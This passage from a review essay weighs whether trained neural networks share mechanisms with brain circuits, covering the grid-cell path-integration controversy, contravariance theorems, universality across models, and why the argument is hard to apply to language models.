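The shading result means that when a network unit has the tuning of a simple cell, the name "edge detector" could be wrong for the unit, the neuron or both. It doesn't show that simple cells compute shape from shading. In the shading network, the hidden units connect directly to the output units, so researchers can read a hidden unit's projective field from its output weights. In a deep classifier they have to follow a unit's effects through many layers, and in an animal they rarely know all of a neuron's targets.

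### Grid cells and path integration

Grid cells are not sensory neurons, but no claim of convergence has received closer scrutiny. They are found in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. As an animal walks around, each grid cell fires at many places, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers also call this lattice hexagonal, because each firing place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells in the same group, or module, share a lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, each fire at only one or a few places.

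A popular theory is that grid cells serve path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. A network can learn this task from simulated walks. It receives a starting position and then a velocity at every step, and must report its current position. Such networks are usually recurrent, meaning that their units feed back to one another, so the network can keep a running total.

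Two groups reported grid-like units in such networks in 2018. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found them in standard recurrent networks, though the lattices were often square, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind used a more elaborate network that had an extra layer with dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

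In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained hexagonal lattices by preventing the units' activity from becoming negative, and offered a theory of why this works. They had earlier objected that Banino's patterns were no more hexagonal than low-pass filtered noise, which is random noise with its fine detail removed. Such noise consists of blobs of roughly equal size, some of which line up by chance.

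### How the target can produce the lattice

In most of these studies, the network had to report its position by reproducing the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one location, rather than by giving two coordinates. The results depended heavily on the exact shape of these responses.

In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, a hidden unit's map of activity across the room is a sum of waves. If $\tilde p(k)$ is the strength of the target responses at spatial frequency $k$, then in a simplified version of training each wave grows at the rate

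$$|\tilde p(k)|^2-\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all frequencies. The frequency at which the targets have the most power therefore comes to dominate.

A worked example compares three possible targets. The first is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump of width 1. The other two subtract a bump of width 2 from it, which leaves a ring of negative values around each place. The two bumps have the same total volume in the second target and the same height in the third.

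| Spatial frequency $k$ | Power of a single bump | Difference, equal volumes | Difference, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The single bump and the difference with equal heights both favour a frequency of zero, which means uniform activity. Only the difference with equal volumes favours waves of a particular length, and doubling the width of its bumps doubles that length.

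Requiring activity to be non-negative then determines how the waves are arranged. Three waves of amplitude 1, oriented 60 degrees apart, add up to a hexagonal pattern that rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5. Two such waves at right angles give a square pattern that ranges from 2 to −2. The hexagonal pattern suits units that cannot go below zero because its troughs are shallow relative to its peaks.

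This derivation does not involve velocity or movement. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that a shallow network could develop grids when trained to reproduce such targets without velocity input.

### Eleven thousand training runs

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on walks through a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the type of recurrent network, the units' nonlinear function, the training algorithm, dropout, the random seed and the format of the target. Because they could not cover every combination, they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

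A network passed the test of path integration if its average position error was below 10 centimetres. To look for grid cells, the researchers used the grid score, which is high when a unit's map has the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal lattice. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. This criterion is generous, and some units that passed it had triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern.

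Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one unit that passed. Whether lattices developed depended on the format of the target. Networks trained to report coordinates or to reproduce Gaussian place cells did not develop them. The networks that did were trained on a target called a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales activities to add up to 1, which gives the narrow and the broad bump roughly equal volumes, as in the third column of the table.

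The earlier publications had described a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used softmaxes. No grids appeared when they trained networks on the target as described. They then searched closely among differences of Gaussians for which the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the networks trained on softmaxes, and two other runs with its settings but different random starting points scored poorly.

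The successful networks also lacked important features of the animal's system. Nearly all had only one module, and its grid spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the target. When the simulated place cells fired in several places and their firing fields varied in width, as in real place cells, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grids.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the researchers' choices had built the lattice into the training target. If they are right, the grid-like units are not evidence that grid cells are for path integration, since networks can do path integration without forming a lattice, and the lattice also appears in networks that weren't trained on the task.

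### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agreed with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and do not emerge otherwise. They also released code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets, and showed that grids survived small changes in the width of the softmax targets.

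Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied with further experiments in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The new code used an architecture similar to Banino's, silenced half of the relevant units at each training step (dropout), and produced square lattices. With less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different training algorithm, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked position as well as before. In the original architecture, Gaussian targets 5 to 50 centimetres wide gave no better lattices than filtered noise did.

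Both groups could be right about the width of the softmax targets in their own simulations, since Sorscher's group tried widths of 11 to 13 centimetres and Schaeffer's tried 8 to 20. Over the wider range, grids appeared at some widths but not others, even when Schaeffer and colleagues used networks as large as Sorscher's. They also found that preventing negative activity raised the scores for square lattices even more than those for hexagonal ones, contrary to the theory.

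The theory therefore explains why most targets fail, but it does not reliably predict which runs succeed. The 2022 reply has a more serious problem as a defence of the link with path integration, because if the theory is correct, success depends on the target's spectrum, which is close to what the critics were claiming.

Other evidence suggests that path integration alone is not enough. In *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), Xu, Gao and colleagues obtained hexagonal lattices by requiring equal steps through space to change the network's activity by equal amounts, whatever their direction. Without this constraint, Gaussian targets produced no lattices. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) even reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. That weakens the link with navigation,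 though the claim needs the comparison with filtered noise as much as Banino's did.

### Predicting recordings from the mouse

In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues found more support for the path-integrating networks. The responses of the networks' units predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. This seems hard to reconcile with networks that have few grid cells and only one module.

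Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the method, which fits each neuron's responses with a weighted sum of the units' responses. The more varied the units are, the easier it is to find a sum that fits. They measured variety by the participation ratio,

$$D=\frac{\big(\sum_r\lambda_r\big)^2}{\sum_r\lambda_r^2}$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance of the responses along dimension $r$. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and if all the variance lies along one dimension the ratio is 1. Networks with higher ratios had predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found similar relationships for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A good fit to recordings may therefore reflect a rich set of responses rather than a shared mechanism.

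### What path integration might still explain

By 2026 researchers were debating which features of grid cells each requirement placed on a model explains, rather than whether networks trained to path-integrate develop grids. Dorrell and Whittington reject the account based on differences of Gaussians, but they still think grid cells serve path integration. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal maps, but their units' lattices fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart, which physiologists have not seen in animals. When a model must also path-integrate, the lattices share one orientation.

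Path integration offers a functional reason for the lattices within a module to be aligned. If they are all shifted copies of one another, the currently active neuron and the animal's next step determine which neuron should be active next, wherever the animal is. No such simple rule exists for lattices at different angles. On this account, the hexagons come from the way the network has to encode position. To get several modules, a model also needs an objective that rewards codes from which a nonlinear decoder can recover position.

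The critics have since taken a similar approach. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network to path-integrate and to spread its codes for different places as far apart as possible. It developed several modules without simulated place cells as targets.

Grids appear only for particular parameter values, but Dorrell and Whittington do not consider this damning, since a theory can be correct within a limited range. One of their peer reviewers objected that researchers cannot adjust parameters until grid cells appear and then treat their appearance as evidence of what grid cells do. The objection is sound for claims based on convergence, but a carefully adjusted network can still be a useful model of a circuit whose function is known from other evidence. However, the peer reviewers also thought that Dorrell and Whittington's review article overstated the experimental evidence for path integration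 in animals, and the two agreed to tone down their claims.

In 2025 Redman and colleagues reported that grid cells within one module differ slightly in spacing and orientation, and the units in Sorscher's network show roughly similar variation. The training target determines the average spacing but does not obviously determine this variation, so the match is stronger evidence for the network than the lattice itself.

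### Controls for a claim of convergence

If a task causes a feature, the feature should survive changes to the training that leave performance on the task intact. The grids did not survive when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the target or the dropout rate. The best changes to try are to parts of the training that might have introduced the feature unintentionally. Olshausen and Field ran a control of this kind by training on artificial images.

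Researchers also need to report how many networks they trained and how many of them produced a match. Suppose a feature appears in one run out of 1,086, only because of a lucky combination of settings. A group that trains 1,000 networks has about a 60% chance of finding at least one example, which could look impressive on its own. Zhou and colleagues sorted the results of all 200 starting points for their collision detector, which gave readers a much better idea of what the task favours.

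The share of trained networks that develop a feature depends on which settings the researchers try, so it is not the probability that the task produces the feature. Comparing shares between settings is more useful. Path-integrating networks developed grids far more often with softmax targets than with Gaussian targets, which shows that the choice of target affects whether grids form.

Lehky and Sejnowski's point about projective fields calls for testing how a unit affects the network's output, because a unit might have perfect hexagonal tuning and contribute nothing to the estimate of position. Researchers can examine the unit's outgoing weights, then silence it and compare the increase in error with the increase from silencing other equally active units. In 2023 Vemund Schøyen and colleagues removed units from a trained path-integrating network that contained grid-like units. The network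 depended mainly on units whose activity formed bands across the room, rather than those with the highest grid scores.

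## Whether a circuit explanation carries over to a trained network

A match in tuning can survive every control and still leave open whether the unit works the way its biological counterpart does. Researchers who apply an animal's explanation to a network usually rely on an argument like this one, whether or not they spell it out:

1. The network and the animal perform the same task under similar constraints.
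2. Under those constraints, only a few mechanisms perform the task well.
3. The network and the animal therefore probably share a mechanism, and an explanation of one also explains the other.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because "few" might mean two mechanisms. If 90% of networks trained on a task learn one mechanism and 10% learn another, two networks picked at random will agree 82% of the time. But if the animal uses the rarer mechanism, only 10% of the networks will match it. Zhou and colleagues' single-unit collision detectors had this problem, since two mechanisms worked and the one unlike the fly's was more accurate.

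### The same task under similar constraints

Designers define a network's task through a loss and a set of training examples, but nobody has defined an animal's task this way. Flyvis learned to estimate motion at every point of an animated film, whereas a fly uses motion signals to keep a steady course and to escape from approaching objects. A circuit good enough for steering might estimate motion poorly at many individual points.

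Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend the inference from shared performance to shared mechanism, but they list constraints on evolution that don't apply to a network's designer. Neurons operate at their own speeds, use energy, and have to develop in an embryo from proteins the animal can make. Cao and Yamins expect solutions to differ where the task or the available mechanisms differ.

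The cases so far suggest that some of these constraints strongly affect what a network learns. Narrowing one layer turned oriented filters into round ones, and adding noise made Mano and colleagues' units selective for direction before the final subtraction. Supporting the first premise therefore takes more than a general resemblance between network and animal. Researchers need to know which constraints shape the feature they want to explain, and whether both systems face them.

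An animal's mechanism may also owe more to its ancestry than to its task. Cao and Yamins describe four possible histories:

- Only one evolutionary path leads to an animal that can do the task.
- Distant species evolve similar solutions independently.
- Several different solutions are possible, but only one ever evolved.
- Several different solutions evolved.

They expect a trained network to resemble the brain only in the first two cases. But the third can look just like the first, because in both, every living species with the ability shares one mechanism. Sound localisation seems to be an example of the fourth, since owls and mammals apparently represent interaural time differences (ITDs) differently.

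### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins's main support for the second premise is what they call the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller and less varied the set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. In symbols,

$$S_A \subseteq S_B$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two sets of solutions. Many kinds of network could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so a network that succeeds is more likely to resemble the primate visual system, which can also recognise objects.

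Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, which is true of its claim about the number of solutions but not of its claim that the remaining solutions are more alike. For example, if three solutions lie at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, where distance represents how much their mechanisms differ, the average distance between pairs is 6.7. If a harder task rules out the middle solution, the average rises to 10. Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that every task has a unique solution.

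In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined degeneracy in 3,400 recurrent networks. Degeneracy means that different parameters or mechanisms produce the same performance. The networks learned four tasks, including path integration and remembering the latest signal on each of several channels. The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the time a network had to remember something, or requiring a second output. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points and stopped training when the error reached a fixed threshold.

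Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics, or how their activity changes over time, more alike, but made their weights less alike, even after the researchers reordered the units to find the best match. An explanation of what a network's activity does is therefore more likely to carry over to another network than an explanation of which units connect to which. Adding channels makes a task harder mostly by repeating it rather than changing its nature, so these results may not apply to tasks that are hard in other ways.

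Detecting motion at one point is one of the simplest sensory tasks. The contravariance principle predicts that such a simple task has many solutions, and researchers have proposed several. The principle therefore gives little reason to expect that a network trained only to detect motion will use the fly's mechanism. Where networks did develop fly-like details, much of the constraint came from anatomy their designers supplied.

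Noise makes a simple task harder, which may be why it brought Mano and colleagues' networks closer to the fly. Cao and Yamins suggest in a footnote that making the network just large enough for the task could also help. They cite a small, apparently near-optimal circuit that flies use to track their heading. But training the collision detectors produced two solutions even with a single unit.

Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike at every level they measured. The footnote may still hold, because even their smallest networks had 32 units, which is probably more than the easier tasks need. They also adjusted training so that networks of all sizes changed their internal features by a similar amount. With standard training, larger networks tend to stay closer to their random starting features, which can make them less alike.

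### Theorems about matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) state the principle as theorems. They distinguish two ways in which layers of two networks can match. In a weak match, a linear formula converts one layer's responses into the other's. Because the formula can mix units, the individual units in the two layers can be quite different. In a strong match, each unit in one layer has a counterpart in the other with the same response, apart from its scale.

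The first theorem concerns two networks that match weakly in two successive layers, measured before the nonlinear function acts. If that function sets negative values to zero, each unit's response bends at the point where its input crosses zero. When the next layer uses the unit, the bend affects that layer too, and no linear formula can straighten it out. The other network must therefore have a unit that bends in the same place. It follows that

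$$\text{share of matched units} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer. The number $m$ measures how hard the task is. It is the smallest number of nonlinear units that this layer needs for a network of the given design to reach a certain accuracy. In a layer of 100 units, a task that needs 80 of them guarantees that at least 80% have counterparts. A task that needs five guarantees only 5%, so the theorem gives little help with simple tasks in large networks.

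The second theorem does not assume that the networks match in the middle. If they match weakly at the final layer and have no redundant units, the match spreads backwards through the earlier layers. There are exceptions, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible parameters. Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also give an approximate version:

$$\text{share of matched units} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{e^2\,L_1^2 L_2^2\cdots L_n^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

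Here $e$ is the mismatch at the final layer, $\theta$ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched, and each $L$ limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backwards. With $e = 0.1$, $\theta = 0.9$, $d = 100$ and four steps, at least 99% of the units match if every $L$ is 1. If every $L$ is 3, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real networks.

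They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is likely to be "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether trained networks and brains are minimal, and whether training tends to reach the exceptional parameters. They suspect that brains are close to minimal because spare neurons use energy.

The theorems also assume that both networks use the same nonlinear function, so they do not apply to pairs like the correlator and the energy model, which use different ones. Physiologists still disagree about whether T4 cells amplify preferred motion, so nobody can say which nonlinear function a network should share with these cells. Gabor-like filters, which Yamins and Nayebi use as an example, also fit poorly with a theory based on hard tasks, because K-means clustering produces them too. The structure of photographs may explain these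 filters better than the difficulty of recognising objects.

### Universality among networks

Networks trained on the same task can't all match the animal's circuit if their circuits differ from one another. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as universality. They had found both curve detectors and frequency-boundary detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two later classifiers, and reported that some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places.

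They called this evidence anecdotal and said that stronger evidence would require finding the same features over several layers of several models, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector can respond to many of the same photographs.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested universality on a task with known mathematics. Their networks learned to combine the elements of a group, as in addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. One way to do this is to represent each number as a rotation, combine the rotations, and give each possible answer $c$ the score

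$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{12}\right)$$

The correct answer always scores 1, whichever whole number $k$ the network uses. For 9 + 5, the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87 if $k = 1$ and −0.87 if $k = 5$. A network can add the scores for several values of $k$ to make the correct answer stand out.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used algorithms from one mathematical family, which includes this one. Which members of the family a network learned, and in what order, varied with its random starting point. Someone who understood one network would therefore know the general algorithm of the next but could be wrong about how its units were tuned. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm, so the finding that these networks share a general algorithm depends partly on who analyzes them.

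In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, increasingly represent the world in the same way because the same reality produced the data. They tested this by checking whether vision and language models represented the same items in a set of captioned images as most alike. Agreement rose as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models could also score high on this measure while computing their representations in different ways, because it compares only which items they represent as similar.

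Yamins and Nayebi review more recent tests, including a 2025 comparison of several dozen language models, which found that layers at the same relative depth tend to arrange their responses similarly. Another 2025 study compared image networks unit by unit. It found more agreement than expected by chance, but little sign of matching units in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Yamins and Nayebi think this study examined a part of the transformer where their theory predicts no matching units.

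The evidence for universality is fairly good for the overall arrangement of responses and for some early visual features. It is much weaker for the connection weights, which a circuit explanation depends on.

### What neuroscience methods find in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording questioned whether the methods that produce such explanations work. In 2017 they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely, while it ran three video games. Removing some transistors stopped one game from starting but not the other two. These transistors carry out basic logical operations that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were specific to that game. Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not to represent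 brightness.

This problem affects explanations of both animal circuits and networks, since researchers use such methods on both. The usual reply is that neuroscientists do better when they combine methods and test a specific hypothesis. The account of the fly's motion circuit, for example, draws on wiring, recordings and silencing experiments. Researchers who apply that account to a network start with definite predictions, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately analysed the chip without using their knowledge of how it works.

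Even so, the results can depend on how researchers remove a part. Dhawan disabled each of flyvis's 604 classes of connection in three ways: setting its signal to zero, replacing the signal with its average from other test films, and replacing it with the signal from a different stimulus. On average across ten models, only six or seven classes ranked among the 20 most important for detecting an ordinary grating under all three methods. Researchers who report that a connection is important to a network therefore also need to report what replaced its signal.

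### Good predictions for the wrong reason

Researchers can use a network trained to classify photographs to predict how neurons in the monkey's visual cortex respond to new photographs, by fitting a weighted sum of the units' responses to each neuron. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that such predictions can be accurate even when the network and the brain use different mechanisms, because many properties of natural images vary together. A neuron that responds to the shape of a cat and a unit that responds to cat fur will both prefer photographs of cats. An image of a cat with the skin of an elephant can distinguish reliance on shape from reliance on texture, and standard classifiers tend to call it an elephant while people call it a cat. Bowers and colleagues recommend more experiments that vary one property at a time.

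Cao and Yamins reply that the activity of these neurons is very hard to predict. They argue that it would be close to a miracle if a network trained only on labelled photographs predicted it without sharing something important with the brain. They point to controls in which untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers of the trained network predicted the neurons less well.

These controls are good evidence that training and layer matter, but they do not rule out Bowers's explanation, because a network that had learned to recognise fur would also predict a shape-selective neuron better than an untrained network would. Emerson and colleagues' experiment with flickering bars in the cat was more decisive because the rival models predicted different results.

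### Several explanations of one network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that had learned simple logical operations, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for an exhaustive search of possible circuit explanations. Several incompatible explanations of the same network passed the tests researchers commonly use.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden units:

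$$h_1=\max(0,a+b),\quad h_2=\max(0,a+b-1),\quad h_3=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_4=\max(0,b-a)$$

Its output is

$$y=\tfrac12\,(h_1-2h_2)+\tfrac12\,(h_3+h_4)$$

and it answers "yes" if $y$ is above 0.25. If exactly one input is on, each half of the formula contributes 0.5. Otherwise, each contributes 0. Silencing $h_3$ and $h_4$ changes none of the answers, so one researcher might conclude that the network counts the active inputs and makes a correction when there are two. Another might silence $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead and conclude that it compares the inputs in both directions.

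Each researcher has found only part of the mechanism, though that part is enough to do the task. A stricter test would reveal this, because each explanation predicts an output of 0.5 for "yes" when the intact network gives 1. Showing that a borrowed explanation is sufficient is therefore a weak result unless the researchers also test rival explanations. The hand-written curve circuit has this limitation too. For some purposes, though, a unique explanation may be unnecessary. An engineer can use either of two explanations if both predict the effects of every change the engineer might want to make.

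### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, deliberately built a model that violates the first premise. They connected a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly. They took the connections between the neurons and the strengths of those connections from the worm's connectome, and did not train them. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections.

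The only trained part was a separate artificial network, which converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. It learned by trial and error to imitate the movements of real flies. The model walked very realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like those of a real fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons, so the model cannot show how either animal moves.

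Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning happened in the trained part. They did not test this, and a reviewer asked them to try a random network and a shuffled connectome. Reviewers also pointed out that both worms and flies move rhythmically, so the worm's circuit may have contributed a useful rhythm. The simulated neurons were rhythmically active, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the moving legs.

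One reviewer asked how the researchers could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not known about the worm. Testing the model at levels other than behaviour, such as neural activity, would help. Flyvis also has a large trained decoder, but its simulated neurons matched many recordings not used in training. The worm-fly model has no comparable support, because it has only reproduced the behaviour it was trained to copy.

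### The cases at four levels

The table shows the main cases by the four levels of match. "Not tested" means the studies in the earlier sections report no such comparison with an animal.

| Case | Behaviour | Tuning | Wiring | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor-like filters and simple cells | Not tested | Shown, but usually with too few shapes | Failed: first-layer units read pixels directly | Removing parts not tested; altered visual experience had similar effects |
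| Round filters and the retina | Not tested | Shown when the first stage is narrow | Order of stages shown; rows of round inputs nearly guaranteed by the design | Not tested |
| Curve detectors | Not tested | Weak evidence from one V4 neuron | Known in the network only | Not tested |
| Frequency-boundary detectors and mouse visual cortex | Not tested | Loose match | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small networks with the fly's inputs | Not tested | Most listed properties shown | Inputs supplied; most signs and speeds learned correctly | Not tested |
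| Collision detectors and LPLC2 cells | Not tested | Shown in one solution, failed in the other | Branches supplied; one solution learned the reverse arrangement | Not tested |
| Flyvis | Reverse-phi partly shown; stationary illusion failed | Light and dark preferences shown; preferred directions often wrong | Supplied | Silencing T4 and T5 usually disrupted motion estimates; the standard pathway alone usually failed |
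| MotionNet and primates | Several human errors shown | Shown for V1, partly for MT | Failed to match the popular model | Not tested |
| Sound localisation in simulated rooms | Many human results shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tone detection and Jeffress's model | Human detection rates shown, but used in training | ITD tuning shown, with many peaks outside the natural range | Failed: no delay lines | Not tested |
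| Path-integrating networks and grid cells | Can track position | Shown only for some training targets | Not tested | Removing grid-like units mattered less than removing band-like ones; no matching test in animals |

Flyvis is the only model here in which researchers have silenced parts corresponding to identified neurons and compared the results with experiments in the animal. It is also the only one whose designers supplied the wiring, so no network that developed its own wiring has had an equivalent test.

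### Why language models are harder

Explanations borrowed from neuroscience would save the most work on large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, but the argument is also hardest to apply to these models.

Neuroscientists have no mapped circuit for language, so there is no circuit explanation to carry over to a language model. Other animals don't have language, and researchers can seldom record from single neurons in people or trace their connections. By contrast, they know the inputs, the timing and the effect of silencing for T4 cells. A match between a language model and scans of the human brain could still support a claim about the overall arrangement of responses.

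Language models also lack named parts that recur from one training run to the next. Units at the same position in two language models trained from different starting points may have nothing in common. Dhawan could silence the same cell types in all 50 flyvis models because each one has T4c and Mi4 units.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, carries a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to it the results of attention, which moves information between words, and of a small feedforward network. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts counterparts across models for units inside the feedforward networks and for parts of attention, but not for single numbers in the residual stream. If this is right, it would help carry an explanation from one language model to another, but it would not supply a biological circuit to start from.

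A language model's range of inputs is also harder to test than a fly's. The fly's visual system can receive countless images, but theories of motion detection identify the properties that matter, so researchers can cover much of what a detector does by varying direction, speed, contrast and spacing. No theory lists the properties to vary for a language model, and one that divides text into 50,000 kinds of fragment could receive about $10^{94}$ different sequences of just 20 fragments. An explanation that works on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text. In Huang and colleagues' much simpler networks, training that changed internal features more strongly made the dynamics more alike but performance on longer trials more varied.

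Many units in language models respond to several unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online essays on interpreting such models, reported in 2023 that extensive superposition had made it much harder to find structure like InceptionV1's families of related units. Sparse autoencoders only partly solve this, because the features they find depend on the settings, as they did for curves in InceptionV1. If a biological explanation assigns a job to each neuron, it is therefore not obvious which parts of a language model correspond to those neurons.

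### Borrowing a method, a hypothesis or a conclusion

Researchers can borrow methods from neuroscience without facing these difficulties, because a method can work on a network that shares no mechanism with the brain. Cammarata and colleagues' tuning tests would have been just as useful if the mammalian brain had no curve detectors. Researchers can check whether a borrowed method works on networks by trying it on one whose mechanism they already know.

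Researchers need some reason to test a hypothesis borrowed from neuroscience, but the test can be useful even if the hypothesis is false. Ghosh and colleagues compared their basic spiking network with Jeffress's coincidence detectors and found that the network's tuning was inverted, but the comparison still helped them decide what to measure. Trained networks can also be a source of hypotheses about the brain. For example, frequency-boundary detectors in a classifier gave researchers something to look for in the visual cortex.

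In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues applied one such idea, the global workspace, to language models. In the original theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them at once. Some scientists regard this sharing as the basis of consciousness.

Researchers can apply the idea to a language model without assuming that the model works like a brain. They can test whether a limited part of its internal activity carries information that many later components use, and whether disrupting that part impairs tasks that combine several pieces of information more than it impairs routine ones. Positive results would support a description of how information moves through the model, based on evidence from the model itself.

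The model's flow of information, though similar to that of a global workspace in people, supports the inference that the model is conscious only if the theory is correct about people, sharing information is sufficient for consciousness and doesn't merely accompany it, and the differences between a transformer and a brain don't matter. No experiment on the language model alone can establish the first two conditions.
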